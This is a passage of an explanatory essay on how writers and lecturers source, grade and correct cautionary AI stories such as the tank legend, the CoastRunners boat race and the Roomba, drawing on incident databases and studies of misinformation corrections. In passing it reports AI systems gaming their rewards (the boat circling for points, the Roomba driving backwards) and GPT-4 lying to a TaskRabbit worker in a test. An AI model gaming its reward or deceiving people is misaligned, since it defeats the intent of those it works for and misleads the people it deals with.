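The AI Incident Database distinguishes between a report, which is a source document, and an incident, which is its editors' short account of what happened. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors to ask before adding an incident. Was there a specific event? Can anyone identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the harm? Was there any harm, or a credible near miss? Does at least one source support the essentials?

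Their first choice is a public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing or a company disclosure. Next comes independent reporting with clear sources, followed by specialised or local reports with facts unavailable elsewhere. They accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. They advise against rewritten news stories and untraceable screenshots.

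These rules suit a register of harms, but a lecturer needs slightly different ones. The database records public allegations without judging whether they are true. Its editors normally leave out thought experiments and failures confined to testing, so the boat race wouldn't qualify. The tank story probably wouldn't either, because nobody can identify the event. It is in the database anyway, which is odd even by older standards, since the AI Incident Database describes an early round of collecting that excluded hypothetical cases. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers to cite the underlying reports along with the incident page, and anyone who did that for the tank story would soon notice that the event can't be identified.

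The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that relies much less on human judgement. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A model then writes the title and summary from three articles, chosen by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries. The OECD says it doesn't independently verify the information.

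This is a sensible way to keep up with thousands of articles, but three famous outlets repeating one colonel's speech would look like three sources. The monitor also collects articles for only four days after an event and is likely to record later ones as a separate event, so a late correction might never be attached to the story it corrects.

The OECD has also designed a standard form for reporting incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible criteria from four existing systems and kept 29, of which seven are compulsory. The compulsory criteria include a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's connection to it. These four all describe the event, but someone telling a cautionary story also needs to record how anybody knows that it happened.

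### A policy brief and some lecture notes

A short document for busy readers can still cite its stories properly. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) explain specification problems to policymakers in about ten pages. They mention the boat race in a single clause and cite OpenAI's post in an endnote. For the tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents, they cite Lehman and colleagues. They introduce King Midas and the genie as fictional. They also discuss a tool Amazon developed to rate job applications, which gave lower ratings to résumés containing words such as "women's", and say it is unclear how far the company used it in practice.

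The brief's weakest source is for its story about a captive dolphin in Mississippi. The dolphin's handler rewarded it with fish for bringing in litter, so it hid litter in a corner and tore off small pieces to trade. The endnote cites a 2003 newspaper article, so a reader who wants to find out who observed this has to start there. The flaw is small because the brief uses the dolphin only to show that the problem isn't unique to machines.

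People who taught the tank story often did worse. According to notes for a 2002 lecture at Rice University, the US military had tried the idea in the 1991 Gulf War, with unmanned tanks that did nothing on sunny days and fired wildly on hazy ones. Null and Lobur told their own version as fact in their 2003 textbook, and it was still in the third edition about a decade later. Blay Whitby did better in a 2012 beginner's guide to AI, where he called the story a "famous AI urban myth" before telling it.

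### References to papers that nobody wrote

Hamblin's article exists, but a writer who gets references from a language model can't assume that the cited works do. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) studied 100 invented citations in papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. The citations appeared in 53 papers, about 1 percent of those accepted, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Two-thirds of the citations were complete fabrications.

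Teachers of computing have the same problem, though they should know better than most. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Hua and colleagues (2026) checked papers from their field's Technical Symposium and confirmed three invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Those 17 appeared in 2.3 percent of the 2026 papers, a small but growing share.

Invented references are hard to spot because they look right. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier test by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the models had often combined real authors with made-up titles. Both models are old now, and GPT-4 invented far fewer references than GPT-3.5, 18 percent compared with 55. But *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references, found that invented references disproportionately credit scholars who are already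 prominent. A lecturer who asks a chatbot for the original tank paper might well get a convincing title with Marvin Minsky's name on it, and would have some reason to believe it because Minsky did tell the story.

Ansari wants conferences to check automatically that every reference exists. That would catch the imaginary Minsky paper but miss the Dreyfus article, which is real but isn't evidence for the event. Only someone who opens the source and looks for the supporting sentence will catch both. Atherton and McGregor already forbid their editors to rely on a citation, quotation, date or link from an AI system without opening the source. Teachers have even more reason to adopt this rule, because students copy references from slides and seldom suspect that their lecturer got one wrong.

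### What to write down

A useful entry for a cautionary story has six parts:

1. The claim in one sentence, with the conditions that a spoken retelling would need.
2. The original source, and the page, passage or minute of video that supports the claim.
3. Whoever passed the story on, if the writer didn't start from the original.
4. The date the writer opened the original, or an admission that they didn't.
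5. Known doubts, and any false versions in circulation.
6. A grade for how well other people can check the claim.

Five grades are probably enough. The table gives the best source available for each, and what a careful speaker or writer could do with the story:

| Grade | Best source | Talk | Textbook | Campaign | Testimony to lawmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Published data, logs or transcripts | Tell it as fact | Tell it as fact, with figures | Tell it as fact | Tell it as fact and hand over the source |
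| B | A paper or report by those involved | Tell it as fact | Say whose figures they are | Say who reported it | Say who reported it and whether anyone else has confirmed it |
| C | A named person's first-hand account | "Smith says that..." | The same, next to a better-documented case | Check with Smith first | Let Smith testify, or get written confirmation |
| D | An unnamed or second-hand account | Call it unconfirmed, or make it hypothetical | Make it hypothetical | Leave it out | Leave it out |
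| E | No source found | Call it a legend, or make it hypothetical | The same, with the label in the heading | Leave it out | Leave it out |

The rules get stricter from left to right mainly because mistakes have worse consequences. Someone at a lecture can ask where the story came from. A textbook can repeat an error through several editions. Campaigners have opponents who will look for their worst example, and lawmakers may act on what they hear without reading the source.

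The grade applies to a single claim, and one story can contain several. The claim that GPT-4 lied to the TaskRabbit worker gets an A because anyone can read that part of the transcript. The transcript doesn't support the broader claim that GPT-4 is good at manipulating people, so that claim gets no grade from it. A high grade also doesn't show how often the behavior occurs or how hard the researchers had to look for it.

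Grade B includes companies' reports about their own systems. Atherton and McGregor warn that an institution can be a good authority on what it did and still protect itself when discussing who was responsible. A witness before lawmakers should therefore also say whether anyone outside the company has confirmed the account.

This scale favours organisations that can publish their logs over employees who can't. A worker who saw something alarming at an AI company and left without documents gets a C at best, however truthful they are. This is a real drawback, since the companies hold most of the evidence. It matters least in testimony, where lawmakers can question the worker directly. If the worker has to stay anonymous, a named reporter who has confirmed their identity and seen supporting documents can raise the story from a D to a C, and speakers should then attribute it to the reporter. But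 an anonymous story that nobody has checked should stay at D, because listeners can't tell it from a rumour.

### Three entries

These entries for the boat race, the Roomba and the tanks leave out the date the writer opened the source, which each writer has to add.

| | Boat race | Roomba | Tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A program rewarded with the score in the video game CoastRunners circled a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing the race. | A neural network steering a Roomba, rewarded for speed and discouraged from hitting its bumper sensors, learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers there. | An army's neural network learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. |
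| Original source | Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, "Faulty reward functions in the wild", OpenAI, 21 December 2016; there is also a video | A tweet by "Custard Smingleigh" | None found; the earliest known printed version is Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) |
| Passed on by | Nobody, if the writer starts from OpenAI's post | A Tumblr blog, then Krakovna's list | Lecturers, textbooks, television |
| Conditions | A game, with its own score as the reward | One person's vacuum cleaner | Different in every version |
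| Doubts and false versions | Some people call it an Atari game, or say the researchers added the points. | The name is probably a pseudonym. Some people leave out the reward for speed. | The Dreyfuses call it a legend. The decade, the country and the clue all vary. |
| Grade | B | D | E |

The boat race comes close to an A. Anyone can watch the boat going in circles in the video, but the video doesn't show that the program beat human players by 20 percent on average. A textbook that gives this figure should attribute it to OpenAI.

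The Roomba story is harder to grade. The tweet is better than a rumour because it is written in the first person and comes from an account that people can message, but nobody has identified its author by name. A single exchange of messages with the author might raise the grade to a C. Until then, Vamplew's Lego robot is the safer story to cite.

Writing out the Roomba claim in full also exposes an error in the popular version. In Cory Doctorow's telling, the robot was only supposed to minimise collisions, which it could do perfectly by standing still. The original tweet includes a reward for speed, without which the robot has no reason to move.

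For a story with no source, the entry should record who looked and what they ruled out, because five minutes of searching means much less than several years. In Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks*, for example, somebody had suggested that the story came from an Army data-collection project at Fort Carson, whose final report dates from November 1993. Kaufman then found the story in the Dreyfus article from 1992. Anyone who reads that in the entry can skip Fort Carson and look at earlier projects. If one of them failed as the story says, the grade goes up.

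### Is this too much work?

Most people who tell these stories are busy, and some will say that a scheme like this belongs in a library. Krakovna's ten hours of work on her list suggest that the cost is modest. Spread over the 50 examples it had by then, they come to

10 × 60 / 50 = 12 minutes each.

This figure underestimates the whole job, because other people had already found and summarised most of the examples. But even at five times the figure, each story would take an hour, and many lecturers tell the same two or three stories for years.

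Some stories take far longer, as the tank story did, but the scale doesn't require years of searching before a lecture. A lecturer who runs out of time can give the story a D and start it with "suppose", which takes no research. Only someone who wants to say the story really happened needs to do the extra work.

Rekdal also accepts that writers have to weigh the search for primary sources against the time they have. Too many citations can also make a text almost unreadable. In a talk, the audience needs to hear only the wording that goes with the grade, and the rest of the citation can go in the speaker's notes or on a last slide.

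To save every lecturer from doing this separately, somebody could add columns for the conditions and the grade to Krakovna's list. The 62 entries in the earlier copy would take about 12 hours at 12 minutes each, or 62 hours at an hour each. A lecturer preparing a talk would then only have to choose a story, open its source and find the sentence.

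## How should a story be corrected once it has spread?

Linda Null and Julie Lobur told the tank story as fact in the first edition of their textbook, in 2003. They had a good opportunity to correct it when they revised the book, but the story was still in the third edition about a decade later. By then other people had been doubting it in public for twenty years. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* includes a 1994 message in which Fernando Pereira asked an online forum on computer risks whether it had really happened. David Gerhard called it "probably apocryphal" in a technical report in November 2003.

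It isn't clear why the passage survived. Perhaps people revising a computing textbook look for outdated material, and a story about an old army project doesn't seem outdated.

Deleting the tank legend would not have been enough. Null and Lobur used it to support the claim that nobody can understand how a network with more than 10 to 20 neurons reaches its results. If they had cut the story but kept that claim, students would still have been learning the lesson drawn from it.

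### The 38 witnesses

Psychology has a better-studied example. In March 1964 Winston Moseley murdered Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York. Two weeks later the New York Times reported that 38 of her neighbours had watched for more than half an hour, through three attacks, and that nobody had called the police until she was dead. The report prompted Bibb Latané and John Darley to begin their experiments on the bystander effect, the finding that people are more likely to help when alone than when others are present.

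Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, compared the story with the trial transcript and other legal documents. Prosecutors called five witnesses from the apartments overlooking the street. Three had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none of the three reported seeing a stabbing. One witness shouted loudly enough to scare Moseley off, after which Genovese got up and walked round the corner. There were two attacks, not three as in the story, and the second took place in a stairwell that almost none of the known witnesses could see. Some residents said that people had called the police after the first attack, but they made these claims decades later.

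The corrected version is untidy, which makes it harder to teach. Nobody has ever produced a list of the 38. The assistant district attorney said investigators found only about half a dozen usable eyewitnesses, but he also believed that many people had heard the screams, possibly more than 38. So telling students that the neighbours behaved well would be another mistake.

Manning and colleagues looked at ten of the most popular undergraduate textbooks and found the story in all of them. Seven gave it a picture, a box or a section of its own. Drawing on earlier work about errors in psychology textbooks, they suggested that writers rely on secondary sources and keep stories simple to engage students. Both explanations would also fit the tank story.

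The bystander effect doesn't depend on what happened in Queens, since Latané and Darley tested it in experiments. But Manning and colleagues argued that the story had still done harm. Its moral is that groups stop people from helping, and they argued that this had made psychologists slow to study how groups could encourage people to help. This is hard to prove, because nobody knows what psychologists would have studied otherwise.

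Some later textbooks corrected the story only partially. One from Macmillan cites Manning and colleagues and says that the number of witnesses is unclear, but it still says that "no help was forthcoming". Lumen Learning's *The Bystander Effect and Altruism* has a section headed "New Understanding of The Kitty Genovese Case", which calls the newspaper's claim erroneous. Just above that section, the text still asks students why they think "no one helped in any way", so they have to reason from the version that the section rejects.

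Progress in other books may have been slow as well. According to PsyPost's *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates*, Brown and Ferguson rated introductory textbooks from 2018 on a range of myths and disputed topics, including the Genovese story, and found a high degree of bias. That finding covers all the topics together, so it doesn't show how many of the books still repeated the claim that 38 people watched from their windows.

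### Using a story after learning that it is false

A student who reads and accepts a correction may still reason from the old story, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook et al., 2020), a guide by 22 researchers, gives the example of someone who hears that a relative got food poisoning at a restaurant. The person later learns that this was wrong and believes the correction, but still avoids the restaurant.

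In the usual experiment, as *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes it, participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement implies a cause, such as carelessly stored materials, and a later one withdraws it. Participants then answer open questions about what happened. Many still use the withdrawn cause to explain other details of the event, even when they remember the correction.

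Misinformation still influences people's beliefs after a correction, but on average the effect is small. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05 between receiving misinformation with a correction and holding accurate beliefs, where zero would mean that corrections removed the effect completely. They also found that corrections work less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly, and when the correction came late. All three apply to a story that students have read in a textbook and heard in lectures for years. A correction works better when it comes from the source of the error, so Null and Lobur could probably correct their readers more effectively than Branwen can.

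Results from laboratories may also be too optimistic. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined 65 studies and found a correlation of 0.48 between corrections and improved beliefs when researchers had invented the misinformation, but only 0.14 when it came from the real world. Converting a correlation r to standard deviations with

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

gives about 1.09 for invented claims and 0.28 for real ones. The tank story circulates in the real world, but hardly anyone's politics or identity depends on it, so it may be easier to correct than most of the claims behind the lower figure.

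A dispute over another meta-analysis shows how easily these averages can mislead. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín reported that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, not successful. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objected that they had averaged two opposite measures, counting how far people corrected their beliefs as positive and how much of the false belief remained as negative. Simmons compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost makes the diet seem to have done nothing.

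Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same criticism. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that they had wanted to know whether corrections fully succeed, and that only 28 percent of the experiments had measured both outcomes. They estimated the effect of the corrections alone at 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. So the two sides agree that corrections help and that some of the false belief remains. Simmons advises against quoting any such average because the underlying studies differ so much, and that warning also applies to the other figures here.

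Retracted claims may have a weaker lasting effect on judgements about people than on other judgements. *Did he or didn't he?* combined three experiments on retracted claims about a person and found no conclusive evidence that the claims still affected how likeable the person seemed. The results were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

### Rewriting the textbook passage

Lewandowsky and colleagues advise against a bare "this claim is not true", because it leaves people without an explanation of what happened. They recommend stating the truth, warning that a myth is coming, mentioning the myth once, explaining how it misleads, and then repeating the truth. The explanation should cover why people believed the myth and offer a replacement that is no more complicated than the myth.

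The tank story doesn't quite fit this recipe, because nobody can show that it is false. The correction should begin with something known, such as a documented case of the same fault. In a new edition, Null and Lobur could write:

> A network that sorts pictures can learn the background instead of the subject. Thomas Dietterich's team found that their insect classifier was using the bubbles in the alcohol around the specimens. His students had photographed one class of insect at a time, and the bubbles changed from day to day. He now advises researchers to randomise the order in which they photograph specimens. In earlier editions we told a less reliable story as fact, about a US military network that learned to recognise cloudy skies instead of tanks. People have searched for years and found no record of that failure. The story may have grown out of a question that Edward Fredkin recalls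 asking in the 1960s, about whether a tank detector was only telling bright pictures from dim ones.

This version is shorter than the original passage and mentions the legend only once. It also says where the story may have come from, which most readers will want to know when they learn that it probably never happened.

The conclusion also has to change with the new example. Dietterich's team did find out what their network was using, so the claim about 10 to 20 neurons must be removed, or at least supported in a different way.

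The order of a correction's parts seems to matter less than including all of them. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, ran four experiments comparing corrections that began with the myth and corrections that began with the fact. In the first, 588 Americans estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, which the correction had given as 97 percent. People who read the fact first estimated 89 percent on average, compared with 77 percent for those who read the myth first, but their general beliefs about the climate were no more accurate. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* reports two further experiments with 1,046 people, in which putting the facts both before and after the myth worked no better than putting them only after it, even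 two weeks later. Both formats worked very well, so a writer can choose whichever reads better.

A detailed correction probably works better than a quick reply. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* (2025) found that short corrections from users had only a small effect in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, with little sign that adding a link to a fact-check helped. Posting "urban legend!" and a link under a retelling of the tank story probably won't change many minds.

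The effects of even detailed corrections fade, so Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend repeating them. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), simple reminders made the effects of corrections last significantly longer. A lecturer who corrects a story in October could mention the correction again when the class revises for the exam.

### Does admitting a mistake cost trust?

Many people would rather quietly drop a bad story than admit they got it wrong, because they fear how others will react. Studies of whether that fear is justified have had conflicting results.

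Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed that included a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) tweet about a Canadian who had supposedly become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS. The CBC had actually reported this man's claims and later retracted its story. Participants then saw a second feed, which contained a retraction from the CBC, a tweet from someone else questioning the story, both, or neither.

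The retraction worked very well. Only 19 percent of people who saw only the retraction still thought the claim was accurate, compared with 53 percent of those who saw only the outsider's tweet and 63 percent of those who saw neither message. But the retraction also lowered trust in the CBC by 0.11 points on a four-point scale. The gain in accuracy was 0.91 standard deviations, and the loss of trust was 0.12.

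The outsider's tweet lowered trust by only 0.06 points. On these figures, an organisation that cared only about its reputation might do slightly better to say nothing, even if it knew that somebody else would complain. That may be too cynical, because the outsider only raised questions, and proof of the error would presumably have hurt the CBC more. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that admitting an error makes an organisation more trusted. An earlier Swedish study, which Freitag and colleagues summarise, found no such benefit either, though it tested only a small correction about the cost of a water park.

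Scientists seem to fare better when they admit that a result didn't hold up. In *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) asked 4,786 American adults to rate a researcher who had published an interesting result, and then asked how those ratings would change after various events. If the researcher repeated the study, failed to get the same result and published the failure, ratings of ability rose by 0.26 standard deviations and ratings of ethics by 0.44. If the researcher dismissed the failure instead, ability ratings fell by 0.34 and ethics ratings by 0.29. Publishing a failure raised ethics ratings more than having somebody else confirm the result did.

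Both studies compared an admission with a situation in which nobody had reported a problem, so the choice of comparison doesn't explain why trust fell in one and rose in the other. One likely reason is that a scientist can do everything properly and still get a result that doesn't hold up, whereas the CBC's tweet admitted that its reporting "fell short of our standards". Participants in the science study also rated an unnamed person in a series of very short scenarios, which probably made good conduct stand out. Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge that real disputes are messier.

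A lecturer who told the tank story as fact is closer to the CBC's position, because they relied on a source without checking it well enough. They should probably expect to lose a little trust.

Admitting a mistake may damage a lecturer's reputation less than the lecturer fears. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce either their own finding or someone else's. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers meant more damage to the original scientist's reputation, they rated the damage at 2.87 for themselves and 2.24 for others. They also rated the damage lower for other scientists who admitted being wrong (2.09) than for those who stood by the finding (2.38). The participants had volunteered for a survey about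 replication, and about half placed themselves fairly close to its strongest supporters, so other scientists might be less forgiving.

Once other people know about an error, admitting it seems better than defending it. When nobody else has noticed, the reason to correct it is that the audience's beliefs will become more accurate. In the CBC experiment, this effect was much larger than the loss of trust. Some of the researchers behind that experiment argued in a Nieman Lab article that news organisations should accept the short-term damage.

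Correcting other people can also have a downside. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people. Political fact-checks made their beliefs more accurate but lowered their general trust in the news. The experiments didn't test whether debunking an AI story would make people trust AI researchers less.

### A climate film in English schools

Teachers sometimes have to use material they can't rewrite. In 2007 the High Court in London considered this problem in *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education and Skills*. The government was sending *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about climate change, to state secondary schools in England. Stewart Dimmock, a school governor, sued to stop it. English law forbids schools from promoting partisan political views and requires them to present political issues in a balanced way.

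Mr Justice Burton accepted that the film's main scientific argument was broadly accurate, but listed nine "errors" (the quotation marks are his) where he thought it departed from the scientific mainstream. For instance, Gore suggested that melting ice could raise the sea by up to seven metres in the near future, but scientists expected this to take millennia. During the case the government rewrote its guidance for teachers to deal with these points, and Burton allowed schools to show the film with the new guidance. He thought the guidance had to be in the pack with the film, and that a link to a website wasn't enough.

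This is a sensible way to handle a recording that is mostly sound. For example, a lecturer might want to show Marvin Minsky's 2011 video, in which he tells his first-hand story about the Bach chorales and then the tank story. The lecturer could add a note next to the video saying which of the two Minsky had seen for himself. The solution doesn't suit a textbook, because its authors can rewrite the passage. It also depends on teachers reading and using the guidance, and the court had no evidence about what pupils would believe afterwards.

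### What to do after finding a mistake

The first step is to publish a dated note where people found the story. Full Fact does this on its page about the Air Force drone, where it gives the dates of first publication and of an update three days later, and explains that the update added a comment from the Air Force. A note about an error should also give the old claim, the reason for withdrawing it, and any conclusion that changes as a result. If somebody else spotted the mistake, the note should thank them by name, which encourages others to report mistakes.

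The original should stay visible, with a clear label in both the title and the text, for example "Withdrawn: the tank story". If it disappears, people who quoted it can't see what was wrong, and the author may seem to be hiding something. Leaving it unmarked is worse, because new readers will believe it. The Royal Aeronautical Society put its correction on the same page as Colonel Hamilton's story.

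Next, the author should tell the people who reused the story about the correction. A note on a website won't reach a teacher who downloaded the slides two years ago. Textbook publishers can write to instructors who have adopted the book, and a speaker can ask the organisers of the talk to add the correction under the recording. If there are too many people to contact, it makes sense to start with those who will tell the story again, such as teachers and journalists.

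Even researchers who study corrections seem to have trouble replacing an outdated number. Chan and Albarracín found coding mistakes in their 2023 meta-analysis and corrected the average to 0.11. Several papers, including one that Albarracín co-wrote, give it as 0.19, apparently the figure from before the correction. The difference doesn't change the conclusion.

Lists and slides need version numbers and a short record of changes. One line, such as "Version 4, 3 March: removed the Roomba, source unconfirmed", could have explained why the Roomba is missing from the later copy of Krakovna's list. On slides, the version and date can go in the footer so they appear in screenshots.

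A correction should get the same careful checking as the original story. According to McGill University, when the New York Times revisited its faulty coverage of the Genovese murder 52 years later, it put the wrong street name on a photograph.

Small mistakes don't need all of this. Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend leaving a myth alone if it isn't spreading and is unlikely to do harm. If 30 students heard a wrong detail in a seminar, the lecturer can correct it at the start of the next one. Lewandowsky and colleagues also say that corrections rarely strengthen the myth, so fear of doing so is a poor reason to leave a story uncorrected when thousands of people have heard it.

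Organisations that work on AI risk have some examples to follow. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that now concentrates on AI, keeps a public page about its own mistakes, though much of it concerns the charity's advice and management. The Alignment Research Center came closer to correcting a story when it published its fuller record of the TaskRabbit test after the short version had spread. An organisation that gives many talks could combine the two approaches in a page of stories that its speakers have stopped telling, with the reason and date for each. New staff could read it before reusing colleagues' slides.
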